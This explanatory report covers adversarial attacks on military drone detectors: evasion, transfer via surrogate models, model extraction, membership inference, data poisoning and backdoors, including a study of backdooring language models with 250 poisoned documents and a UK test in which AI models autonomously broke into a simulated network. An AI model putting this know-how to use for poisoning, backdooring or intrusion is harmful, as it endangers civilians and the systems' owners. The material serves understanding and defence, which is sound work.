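# Adversarial manipulation of autonomous military systems through their training data and perception

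## How do autonomous military systems learn to see, and where can an opponent interfere?

Adversarial manipulation of a military system means making it misjudge its surroundings by exploiting the way its recognition software learned. Drones, satellites and ground robots that recognise objects mostly use a model, a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Those examples, usually labelled by people, are the training data. A detector is a model that finds objects in sensor data and names their type. Even a fast and very accurate detector can fail on scenes that a human lookout would find easy, and an enemy has the time and the motive to find them.

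Adversarial machine learning is the field that studies such attacks. Its current vocabulary comes from a taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). The taxonomy sorts known attacks by the stage at which they happen, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker controls and knows. Many of its examples are civilian, such as altered stop signs and spam filters, but its category of image data includes infrared, laser ranging and imaging radar, so the terms also apply fairly well to military sensors.

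### One image through a strike drone

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a field test of the Lupynis TFL-1, a small drone from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. A pilot flies it by watching video from its camera. Every later step in the chain depends on what reaches this sensor.

Before any recognition happens, software on a drone of this kind typically preprocesses each frame by shrinking it to a fixed size and evening out the brightness. A distant truck may end up only a few dozen pixels wide, and no later step can recover the lost detail. The frame then goes to the detector. On the Lupynis, this is a deep neural network, a long chain of simple calculations with many adjustable numbers. The Fourth Law trained it on hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects. A typical detector outputs a list of boxes drawn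 on the image, each with a label ("tank") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software discards boxes that score below a chosen threshold.

A tracker links the box in one frame to the matching box in the next, so that the drone keeps following the same car. In the test, the pilot selected a car that an employee was driving down a dirt road, saw a red flash that meant the drone had locked on, and let go of the control stick. Guidance software turned the car's position in the picture into steering commands and flew the drone to the car. The company's system can fly the last 500 metres this way.

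In this design, a person makes the decision before the lock. In the American-made Hornet, which Ukraine also uses, the software may flag an object first and an operator then selects it, in what RFE/RL calls a "choose-and-forget" attack. The difference affects which mistakes a person can catch. An operator who looks over flagged objects can reject a haystack that the detector has labelled a truck. But if the detector fails to flag a real truck, the operator can't correct the mistake unless somebody is also watching the raw video. David Danks, a philosopher writing in IEEE Spectrum in 2020, argued that keeping people involved would weaken most attacks on military AI, because the tricks that fool models rarely fool humans. He made an exception for surveillance systems that sift far more data than people can look at.

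Some Russian drones choose their final target without an operator. On 6 July 2026 a small Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, gives Ukrainian experts' reconstruction of the attack. They believe operators programmed the drone to fly to the station, and on the approach its software picked the final target, probably propane tanks, from what it had learned to recognise. The drone did not reach that target because it failed to steer round a neighbouring building, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

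The drones had cameras but no antennas, and none of the group of about six was transmitting. This supports the reconstruction but does not settle it, because a drone with no antenna could be flying a preset route, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out. The onboard computer, an Nvidia module costing a few hundred dollars, is better evidence. It was unencrypted, and the investigators say its code showed which kinds of object the system would recognise and attack.

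### What training does

"You feed the algorithm a very large number of labeled images," Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy told RFE/RL, and it learns which colours, patterns and textures go with each label. For each training image, the model makes a prediction, and a formula called the loss measures how wrong it is. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. If the image shows a truck and the model gives "truck" a probability of 0.20, the loss is −ln(0.20), or about 1.61. At a probability of 0.90, the loss is about 0.11.

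The training program then calculates, for every adjustable number w in the network, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss L, and moves w a small step in the helpful direction:

new w = old w − η × (∂L/∂w)

Here η is the size of the step. The program repeats this over all the images many times, until the average loss stops falling. Detectors add a penalty for putting the box in the wrong place. The developers then test the model on labelled images they held back from training.

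Training minimises the average loss over the images in the collection, and no other image affects the result. The model usually does well on new pictures that resemble those images. On pictures that don't, which are called out of distribution, its answer is whatever the fitted numbers happen to produce, but a standard detector will still attach a label and a confidence score. Testing on held-back images often misses this problem because those images tend to come from the same collection and share its gaps. A detector trained only on pictures of trucks in summer can pass every such test and then fail to recognise trucks in snow.

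De Cubber suggested that forest-green paint and the "Z" marking of Russia's invasion would be obvious cues for a detector in Ukraine. Such cues stop working when vehicles are repainted, and Russian units have started painting theirs with dazzle stripes. A model that generalises more broadly could help, but De Cubber explained that a military developer might not want one, because a detector trained on military buses should not also identify school buses as targets. Defining targets narrowly enough to spare civilians therefore gives an opponent more ways to disguise vehicles from the detector.

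Training images can also be simulated. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert quoted in Rzeczpospolita, judged that the developers of the Zaporizhzhia drone had trained its software in virtual reality to follow specific objects.

A trained detector normally carries the numbers adjusted during training, while the training images stay with the developer, so an opponent has to find out what was in them some other way. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman gave a popular but different description in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, saying that a drone's AI compares camera images with examples uploaded beforehand. That is a fair account of navigation by stored maps, for which the Zaporizhzhia module did hold terrain images, but it doesn't usually apply to trained detectors.

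### Counting the mistakes

A false negative is an object that the detector missed. A false positive is one that it reported where there was none. Suppose a set of test images contains four trucks and the detector reports five, listed here from the most confident to the least:

| Confidence | What was really there | Correct so far | Precision so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | truck | 1 of 1 | 1.00 |
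| 0.90 | truck | 2 of 2 | 1.00 |
| 0.70 | haystack | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |
| 0.60 | truck | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| 0.40 | shed | 3 of 5 | 0.60 |

The fourth truck got no box. That makes two false positives and one false negative. Precision, the share of reports that were right, is 3/5, or 0.60. Recall, the share of real trucks found, is 3/4, or 0.75.

Both figures move with the threshold. At 0.80 the haystack and the shed disappear, and so does one of the trucks that the detector had found, leaving perfect precision and half the trucks missed. To avoid tying the score to one setting, researchers compute average precision: take the precision at each correct detection, count zero for every truck never found, and average over the real trucks. Here that gives (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 0.69. Mean average precision, the number most laboratory papers report, is the mean of this over all object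 types. If the same detector scored 0.50 on fuel tanks, its mean average precision over the two types would be about 0.59. (Papers also state how closely a box must overlap the real object to count as correct; half is a common requirement.)

Mean average precision is a good measure for comparing detectors but a rather poor one for judging an attack, because a fielded weapon runs at one confidence threshold, against one vehicle at a time. A fall in the score may mean that the detector missed some vehicles, that it began reporting sheds as vehicles, or only that its confidence fell without any detections being lost. These results have very different consequences for the people in those vehicles or sheds. False positives are a problem in current weapons. OBOZ.UA's *Росія все частіше застосовує проти України ударні дрони з ШІ* reports that Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an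 American think tank, said Russia's automatic target recognition produces many of them and that nobody should use it without a human.

### Three places to interfere

An opponent can try to learn what the training data contain, which NIST classifies as a privacy attack. Membership inference is a way to find out whether a particular image was in the training set, and property inference is a way to learn about the set as a whole, such as how much of it shows winter. Model extraction targets the model itself. These attacks do not themselves make a drone miss anything, but an opponent can use them to find gaps in its training.

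An opponent can also poison the training data by inserting or altering examples, either to degrade the model generally or to make it fail on a few chosen targets. A backdoor is a planted fault that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Vassilev and colleagues note that only backdoor attacks require control of both the training data and the finished model's inputs. A supplier could also tamper with the model directly. This matters because few armies build their models from scratch. Ukraine, for example, has taken publicly available models and trained them further on classified battlefield data, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (2025). NIST warns that relying on such ready-made models increases exposure to poisoning.

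An opponent can also leave the model alone and change what its sensors receive, which is called an evasion attack. In the laboratory this often means editing an image file. On a battlefield the opponent can't edit the system's files, but it owns the targets and can paint them, cover them or park decoys beside them. This is why Danks thought it unwise to hope that such attacks would stay rare in war. Armies most want robots for places too dangerous for soldiers, where the other side tends to control the surroundings.

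How well these attacks work depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and design. NIST regards this mainly as a worst case for testing. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works internally but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between. For example, the attacker might know the design but not the numbers adjusted during training.

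NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical, since they need only the access that any user has. They suit cloud services better than drones, because an attacker can't send thousands of test images to an enemy aircraft in flight and read back the results. Alhajjar's *Adversarial Machine Learning*, written for a NATO audience in 2022, describes the usual workaround. The attacker trains a substitute model, called a surrogate, and designs inputs that confuse it. These attacks often transfer, meaning that the same inputs also confuse the target model. Attackers can also learn about a system from its wreckage. The readable module from Zaporizhzhia contained a list of target types, which is less informative than the training data but much more informative than black-box access.

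### Jamming and hacking are different

Jamming hides a signal in noise, whereas an evasion attack supplies false information that the system accepts. Spoofing, which sends a receiver a false signal that it takes for a true one, is also a form of deception, even when the receiver is for navigation. Successful jamming can make deception matter more, because a drone that loses its signals depends more on its detector. Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, described two electronic "domes" over Kyiv in December 2026, one against satellite navigation and one against radio control. UA.News' *Kyiv is being shelled indiscriminately using the Shahed autonomous guidance system* reports that attacking drones fall back on autonomous guidance as a result. Beskrestnov said in Adevărul's *Dronele „Shahed” se transformă în rachete* that some of them keep looking for a target as long as they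 have fuel, and others can strike without identifying one precisely.

Ordinary hacking exploits a flaw in software or in the way people run it, such as an unpatched ground station or a stolen password. NIST leaves such attacks to conventional cybersecurity. When a detector mistakes a haystack for a truck, there may be no such flaw to patch, because the code ran as intended. Cryptographers can prove some ciphers secure, but Vassilev and colleagues say that no comparable proofs exist for the widely used learning algorithms, and that developers adopt many defences because they appear to work. The two kinds of attack can overlap, since someone who breaks into a data store can poison the data inside.

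### How much autonomy in 2026

*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, June 2025) described Russia and Ukraine as still racing to develop and deploy drones of this kind. Eighteen months later, the common arrangement is for a person to choose the target and software to finish the attack, as in the Lupynis test. Drones flown entirely by hand were still more numerous in January 2026 and caused most of the casualties, according to VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu*. Autonomy is newer in ground robots. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* reported on 2 December 2026 that a Ukrainian brigade had tried autonomous navigation for a ground robot during a combat mission.

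In August, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment said that every system then in the field kept meaningful human involvement, especially in choosing targets, according to El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*. Brave1, a Ukrainian state-backed defence technology programme, says a human always authorises the strike. But former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov says in Meduza that Ukraine is also testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently.

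Russia has gone further. By October, Beskrestnov was reporting dozens of Molniya-type drones a day around Zaporizhzhia that navigate and identify targets on their own, according to UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets*. The count comes from one side of the war, and autonomy is hard to establish from outside a drone. But the report is consistent with the recovered hardware, and Lee also describes some of these drones as fully autonomous and others as mixing remote and automatic control. After Russia's strikes on Kyiv on 2 December, Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, wrote that some Russian designs can find, select and strike a target without an operator, using onboard computers that cost about $100.

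People still make decisions in that last arrangement, but they make them earlier. They choose the area, the route, the launch time and which objects go into the training data. Because no operator confirms the target, the categories in that data effectively serve as the target list.

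## How much does an opponent gain by knowing the training data?

An opponent who obtained the training data of a drone like those over Zaporizhzhia would learn its target list and which vehicles, seasons and viewing angles the developer left out. The opponent could also find accidental cues in the images that the model may have learned instead of the vehicles, and could train a copy of the model to practise attacks on. In published tests of such copies, having the right training data raised the success rate of attacks by 2 to 19 percentage points, so the value of keeping the data secret varies widely.

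### Gaps

The simplest gap in training data is a missing vehicle type. For *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) filmed a Jeep from a drone and ran three detectors on the video. None had a "Jeep" category. The one trained on xView, a public collection of overhead images, often labelled the Jeep a building, even when nobody was trying to deceive it. But all three still drew a box around the Jeep in most frames. A detector may therefore mislabel a vehicle that was missing from its training data but still detect it.

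Viewing angle can matter as much as vehicle type, especially for synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds a picture from radar echoes collected along a flight path. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained networks on ATRNet-STAR, a public set of radar images of 40 civilian vehicle models, and tested them at depression angles (how steeply the radar points down) that were absent from training. Networks trained at a single angle scored 83–89% at that angle. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Random guessing would score 2.5%. Every run used the same amount of data, and spreading it over more angles did not help.

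A real collection is usually uneven, with some vehicles covered better than others, so Shaya tested that too. Thirty types had images at two angles and the other ten at only one of them. With a 45° gap, the network named the ten poorly covered types correctly 9% of the time, compared with 22% when no type had images at the test angle. It gave about 90% of their images the name of one of the thirty well-covered types. Shaya's explanation is that the network had learned to treat the look of the second angle as a sign of those thirty. It still scored 69% on them, so a user could easily think that it worked well at that angle. (The network had to pick one of 40 names. A system that discards low-confidence answers might have avoided some of these errors.)

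A gap in the enemy's training data is more useful to an army that can control the missing condition. An army can use a vehicle that isn't in that data or wait for a season that the pictures don't cover, but it can't choose the angle from which an enemy drone films.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that separates the categories in the training data without being part of what defines them. The "Z" marking on Russian vehicles would be one. Shortcuts can also be much less obvious, as in MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles that the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the defence research agency DARPA released in the late 1990s. Networks now score about 99% on it. Shaya blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and left only a 16-pixel-wide frame of ground. A network trained and tested on these frames still named the vehicle correctly 73% of the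 time, compared with 10% for guessing.

Researchers have known about this flaw in MSTAR since 2004, and ATRNet-STAR, collected in several different places, was supposed to be harder. Accuracy on it was still 63% with the vehicle removed from the images. Shaya then trained a network on two simple scenes and tested it on three cluttered ones. Accuracy was 23% on whole images and 31% on the vehicle alone, so the background was now lowering accuracy. A newer model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background even more.

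Shaya's test takes two extra training runs. An opponent who had the training images could run it with the same effort, learn which surroundings the model associates with which vehicle, and choose parking places accordingly. Without the images, the opponent could still expect a change of surroundings to cause mistakes, but would find it much harder to predict which ones.

### Why models trained on similar data share errors

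An attacker who has the model can turn the training calculation round, keeping the numbers fixed and changing the image. The fast gradient sign method, one of the oldest attacks of this type, moves every pixel value x by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss L:

new x = old x + ε × sign(∂L/∂x)

This calculation needs the model's weights, so an attacker without them does it on a surrogate model and hopes the result also works on the target.

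An attack that works on one detector often works on another, partly because of the training data. Suppose two companies train detectors of different designs on the same photographs, in which every fuel truck happens to stand on concrete. The detectors end up with completely different weights, but treating concrete as evidence of a fuel truck lowers the training loss for both, so both are likely to do it. An attacker who finds this weakness in one detector has probably found it in the other.

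Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) argue in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* that two models that fit the same data well will represent those data in similar ways even if their parameters differ, especially if their designs are similar. Models whose lists of categories only partly overlap can represent even the shared categories differently. An attacker therefore benefits from knowing the target model's full list of categories as well as from having pictures of its own vehicles.

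### RAND's experiment on attacker knowledge

Zhang and colleagues tried to measure how much each piece of knowledge helps an attacker. They used CIFAR-10, a public set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten categories, such as trucks, cats and aeroplanes. The defender's model was a simple network that labelled 73% of clean images correctly. The team ran five attacks on it with the fast gradient sign method, giving the attacker different information each time. "Architecture" in the table means the arrangement of the network's layers.

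| What the attacker had | Accuracy under attack | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the model's numbers | 8% | 65 |
| Training data and architecture | 10% | 63 |
| Training data only | 16% | 57 |
| Architecture only | 15% | 58 |
| Neither | 18% | 55 |

Having the training data increased the damage from 58 points to 63 when the attacker knew the architecture, but only from 55 to 57 when the attacker had guessed it wrongly. Knowing the architecture added 6 points with the data and 3 without it. Having both added 8 points, more than the sum of their separate gains, which were 2 for the data and 3 for the architecture. That makes sense if a surrogate imitates its target well only when both its architecture and its training data match, but differences this small could also come from chance variation between training runs. The one-point difference between having only the data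 and having only the architecture is probably not meaningful.

The last row is worrying for a defender because even complete secrecy would have left the model correct on only 18% of attacked images, which Zhang and colleagues consider bad enough to disrupt operations. They still advise protecting training data and technical details, because an opponent without them has to collect and label its own images. The experiment supports secrecy as a way to make an attack more work, but it gives little reason to think that secrecy would keep a model working once the opponent had done that work.

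There are good reasons not to apply these numbers to a military detector. The team warned that results would vary from case to case and recommended that the US Department of Defense repeat the study on its production models. The target was small and undefended, and even the attack made with the least knowledge nearly defeated it, so extra knowledge could make little difference. The attacks also altered every pixel of a digital file, which an army can't do, and in the drone test RAND found that printed patterns were much harder to make work.

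The attacker's own images may also have been unrealistically similar to the defender's, since the team had to blur them heavily to simulate a difference between the two sides' data. When the team repeated the attack with the blurred images, and without knowledge of the defender's training data or architecture, accuracy fell to 20% instead of 18%.

Jalwana and colleagues found the same problem across the field. Nearly all of the 18 earlier attack methods they listed had been tested with surrogates and targets that shared training data. So they collected about 2 million pictures from Flickr and Google and trained surrogates on some of these, with categories that included tanks and warplanes. They then attacked standard models trained on ImageNet, a large public photo collection. Attacks using surrogates that each recognised a single category reduced accuracy by an average of 11% to 21%, depending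 on the variant. This isn't directly comparable with RAND's 55 points, because the images, models and attacks were all different. But it suggests that an attacker who has none of the target's training data does much worse than RAND's did.

An enemy army has one advantage over these laboratory attackers. It owns the vehicles and can photograph them from any angle, in any weather, as often as it likes, while the developer has only what its drones happened to film. But the enemy lacks the developer's exact sensor, other categories and labelling habits.

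### Transfer between newer models

The most careful recent measurement used software that detects faked images of faces. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors, one for each combination of six backbones, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training data. A backbone is the main part of a network, which turns pixels into features that the final layers use. Pretraining is a first round of training on a broad collection of data, before the specialised training. The team altered images to fool each detector, then tested them on the other 59. An attack succeeded if a detector that had recognised the original fake accepted the altered version as genuine.

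They used AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for testing models, and CW–EOT, which looks for changes that still work after small random rotations, shifts and noise. The table shows how many points success rose when the surrogate and target shared a feature, with the other measured features held equal.

| Shared feature | AutoAttack | CW–EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Same backbone | 22 | 13 |
| Same pretraining | 9 | 21 |
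| Same training data | 3 | 19 |
| Same broad family of design | 4 | 7 |

Knowing the training data helped an opponent about as little under AutoAttack as it did in RAND's experiment, but six times as much under CW–EOT. The CW–EOT figure may be the better guide to a physical attack, because a painted vehicle also has to fool a camera that moves and shakes, but this study didn't test any painted vehicles.

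Not knowing the target detector reduced these attackers' success far more than it reduced that of RAND's attackers. Both attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time against the detector they were designed on. Against another detector, the average was 7% for AutoAttack and 20% for CW–EOT. Mamede and colleagues argue that these low averages shouldn't reassure developers. When they combined attacks from a collection of surrogates, excluding any that had the target's backbone or its complete training data, at least one attack worked on 64% of the images for the average detector. Some of the remaining surrogates shared part of the target's training data, as an enemy's surrogate could if an army mixed public images with secret ones.

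The 64% is an upper limit because it assumes that the attacker picks the right attack for each image, which requires feedback from the target system. A tank crew can apply only one paint scheme at a time and may never learn whether it worked.

Tests on object detectors show the same dependence on design. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), images altered to fool an object detector also reduced the mean average precision of a segmentation model, which outlines objects pixel by pixel, from 19.8 to 1.5 on a scale of 100. Although the two models did different jobs, they had the same type of backbone.

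Printed patterns give less consistent results. *AdvSerial* (2026) tested patterns meant to hide pedestrians. One designed against YOLO-v5, part of a popular family of fast detectors, worked 87% of the time on the older YOLO-v2. Patterns designed against YOLO models worked only 4–30% of the time on Faster R-CNN, which finds objects in two stages. Patterns designed against a third type of detector, D-DETR, fooled YOLO models about 74% of the time, while patterns designed against YOLO models fooled D-DETR 16–62% of the time. However, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), which used a different method to make the patterns, reports strong transfer between YOLO models and Faster R-CNN in both directions. An unusual architecture may therefore protect against some attacks but not others.

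The importance of backbones and pretraining is a problem for armies that start from public models, as Ukraine has, because anyone can download those models even if the battlefield images are secret. *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025) describes an attack that uses only a public video backbone to mislead models built on it, without access to their specialised training data and without training a surrogate. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) tested a related method on detectors of AI-generated images. It succeeded 70–100% of the time against a detector built on the backbone it targeted, depending on how closely the training matched. Attacks designed on DINOv2 succeeded about 30% of the time against detectors built on two other backbones. In such cases, knowing which public model was used may help an attacker more than having the secret images.

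The experiments with public backbones show that an attacker can sometimes use a surrogate whose training data doesn't closely resemble the target's, although close resemblance clearly helps. This qualifies the common view that such resemblance is required. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) lists that requirement as a drawback of surrogates, and adds that imitating a complicated model takes a lot of computing.

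### How an opponent finds out

Much of the information is public. xView and MSTAR are open to anyone. Few radar collections are public, so developers and their opponents are likely to start from the same ones. MSTAR's ten categories include the T-72 tank and the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, so any army that owns these can see how they appear in the set. Research papers often give the architecture, the categories and the viewing angles. Shaya's tables show which angle gaps cause the most errors in ATRNet-STAR.

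A captured drone can reveal more than the list of target types found in the Zaporizhzhia module. An opponent who can extract the detector's weights has the white-box knowledge in the first row of RAND's table, without seeing a training image. Even if the weights are encrypted, an opponent who can still run the drone on a workbench can show it one disguised vehicle after another and get the feedback that a tank crew in the field lacks.

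Many people also have access to the images before any drone flies, including the contractors who label them and every partner that stores a copy. Sharing data with allies carries a further risk that better security would not remove. If several countries train on the same images, their models will tend to make the same mistakes, so an attack developed on one country's captured drone is more likely to work on another's.

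An opponent who can query a model but not inspect its internals can try model extraction, which involves sending in many images, recording the model's answers and training a clone on the resulting pairs. *D-ADD* (2025), which proposes a defence, explains that attackers usually lack the original training data and use substitute or computer-generated images. Substitutes work best when they resemble the training data, so an opponent who knows something about that data gets a better clone. Some methods need only the model's label, not a confidence score. An opponent could clone the detector of a captured drone in the same way.

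Membership inference is a narrower attack that tests whether a particular image was in the training set. Models tend to have a lower loss on images they were trained on. If a detector gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on one image of a tank and 0.70 on a similar one, the losses are about 0.01 and 0.36, and the first image is more likely to have been in the training set. To decide what counts as a low loss, the attacker can train surrogate models on known images and compare their losses on images inside and outside that set. The attacker can only check images they already have, and the method gets weaker as the target model gets better at handling new images. Its most practical use here may be to check many images from a public collection at once to find out whether a developer used that collection.

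### How safe are stored data?

An opponent could also steal the collection itself. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published evidence relevant to how hard this would be. The evidence came from Zero Energy, AISI's simulated network of a company doing sensitive research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network had stronger defences than an earlier simulation and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, compromised it without human help in every completed run. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

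The models had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network, where a company would probably keep its training images. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Even a small armed group could afford that much computing.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. Automated protection ran on the computers, but no security team watched the network or responded to alarms. One Windows feature that protects passwords was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked recent security updates. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services from the start, although they had no login details. AISI describes this as starting from "assumed compromise". The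 network was small, with no cloud services or real users. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

Zero Energy is fairly strong evidence about what can happen once an attacker is inside an unwatched network, but weak evidence about how attackers get in. An attacker would still need an insider, an infected device or some other way into a military network with no outside connection. The models also had to recover only a single password record. Copying out years of drone video would take much longer and create traffic that a security team could notice. But an opponent looking for gaps in the training data may need only a list of the categories, with the number of images for each season and angle, which would fit in one small file.

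## Can an opponent corrupt the training data?

An intruder who can copy an army's training images may also be able to change them. An opponent doesn't always need to break in, because much military training data comes from public collections, outside contractors or footage of the opponent's own forces. Researchers have shown repeatedly that altered examples can make a model learn something false. Corrupting a military detector this way looks harder than the best-known laboratory results suggest. In a Dutch test on military vehicles, tampering with a fifth of the images produced the intended mistake at most one time in ten.

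### Wrong labels, altered images and backdoors

The simplest form of data poisoning is a wrong label. If an attacker changes "launcher" to "truck" in the label file, the model learns to repeat the mistake. Anyone who compares the picture with its label can catch this. The attacker can also delete examples, which *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) counts as poisoning. Deleting every winter picture of a launcher is harder to detect, because the remaining examples are all correct and the gap looks like an ordinary shortage of data.

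In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters the pictures and leaves every label correct. In one technique, the feature collision, an attacker who wants a certain launcher to pass as a truck starts with correctly labelled pictures of trucks. They adjust the pixels slightly, so that a person still sees trucks but the network's internal features for the pictures resemble its features for the launcher. In training, the network learns to attach the label "truck" to those features, and it then gives the launcher the same label. *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) traces the technique to 2018 and notes that such collisions can transfer between network designs.

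A backdoor can use either kind of tampering. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) gives an invented example in which the trigger is a small magenta patch. An attacker adds it to some training pictures so that the finished model labels a military jet with that patch as an airliner. The model still recognises the jet correctly without the patch. The developer's test images contain no magenta patches, so the model passes its tests.

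Object detectors can fail in more ways than models that only name what is in a picture. *ODPure* (2026) lists three effects of a backdoor on a detector. The detector can mislabel an object, fail to report it, or report a "ghost" object where there is nothing. On a strike drone, a ghost could be as useful to the enemy as a missed object, because the drone might destroy itself attacking an empty field.

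### The poisoner's problem

Choosing what to alter is an optimisation problem with another one inside it. Write D for the clean training data, P for the poisoned examples, w for the model's adjustable numbers and L for the training loss. The attacker wants to

choose P, with at most k examples, to maximise A(w*),

where w* is the w that minimises L(w; D + P).

The inner problem is ordinary training, which the developer carries out without knowing about P. The result is w*, the model that best fits the mixture. The attacker can influence w* only through P. A measures how well the finished model suits the attacker. For an attacker who wants a generally useless detector, A is the loss on all clean images. For one who wants launchers to go unnoticed, A could be the loss on launchers alone, minus a penalty for mistakes on everything else, since a detector that fails everywhere won't pass its tests.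 Mei and Zhu put poisoning in this two-level form in 2015, according to *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion*.

Solving this exactly would take a great deal of computation, because the attacker would have to train a whole model to evaluate each choice of P. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, mentions a less computationally demanding approach called gradient alignment. The attacker adjusts the poisoned images until the training step they cause points in nearly the same direction as a step that would raise A, so the developer's own training run moves the model in the direction the attacker wants. The attacker has to calculate these steps on a surrogate, so knowing the target's backbone and training data should help here as well.

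### Why rare classes are exposed

Suppose a collection has 100,000 images, and 200 of them show one type of missile launcher. An attacker who alters 20 of those 200 has changed only 0.02% of the collection, but 10% of the images that teach the model to recognize that launcher.

Even 10% may not be enough if the attacker spreads it evenly. Say the attacker relabels 20 launcher pictures, chosen at random, as "truck". If the model gives "launcher" a probability p on all these pictures and "truck" the rest, its average loss over the 200 is

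−0.9 × ln(p) − 0.1 × ln(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 0.9. The model still answers "launcher", with a little less confidence. Now suppose that 25 of the 200 pictures show the launcher under a camouflage net, and the attacker relabels 20 of those 25. Only 5 of the 25 netted launchers still have the right label, so for them the loss is lowest at p = 0.2, and the model calls them trucks. It should still recognise the launcher without a net. (A real network won't match these shares exactly. It may memorise odd pictures, or fail to separate netted launchers from the others.)

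The developer would have trouble noticing the tampering. On a clean test set with the same mix of images, a model that misclassified every netted launcher would make only 25 extra mistakes in 100,000, lowering accuracy by 0.025 percentage points. Mean average precision is more sensitive because it gives each object type equal weight, but in a detector with ten types, a fall of 0.10 for launchers lowers the mean by only 0.01. If the test images come from the same tampered collection, some of them also have the false label, and repeating it raises the model's score.

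### The 250-document study

The best-known evidence that a small number of examples can matter comes from language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* to measure how many poisoned documents are needed to create a backdoor. Earlier researchers had usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text, which would be an impractical amount for a large model.

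The models came in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion adjustable numbers. The team trained larger models on proportionally more text, so the biggest had more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing a trigger phrase followed by random gibberish. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times.

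To test for the backdoor, they gave each model the openings of 300 ordinary texts, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of what it wrote. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and a rise of 50 meant the writing was noticeably damaged. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 in models of every size, where the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at the end of training. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's.

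The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the team further trained a finished model, which is closer to what armies do when they adapt a public model. The team taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a public model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

ExecutiveGov, a US trade site, overstated the result when it wrote that 250 documents can plant a backdoor in a language model "of any size". Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for models larger than those tested, or for more harmful behaviour. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in the first round of training would survive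 the later rounds that commercial models go through.

The study included no vision models, and there are good reasons not to apply the number 250 to a drone's detector. The trigger was the same string of characters every time, whereas a painted mark looks different as distance, light and angle change. The clean text also never showed what should follow the trigger, so it did not counteract the backdoor. By contrast, a tank with a mark on it still looks largely like a tank, and the clean examples teach the detector to label it as one. Writing gibberish is probably also easier to learn than missing one type of vehicle while finding all the others.

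The warning against thinking in percentages probably applies to vision. Adding 50,000 pictures of cars to the collection in the launcher example would cut the poisoned share by a third but do almost nothing to correct the model's mistake about netted launchers.

### Poisoned object detectors

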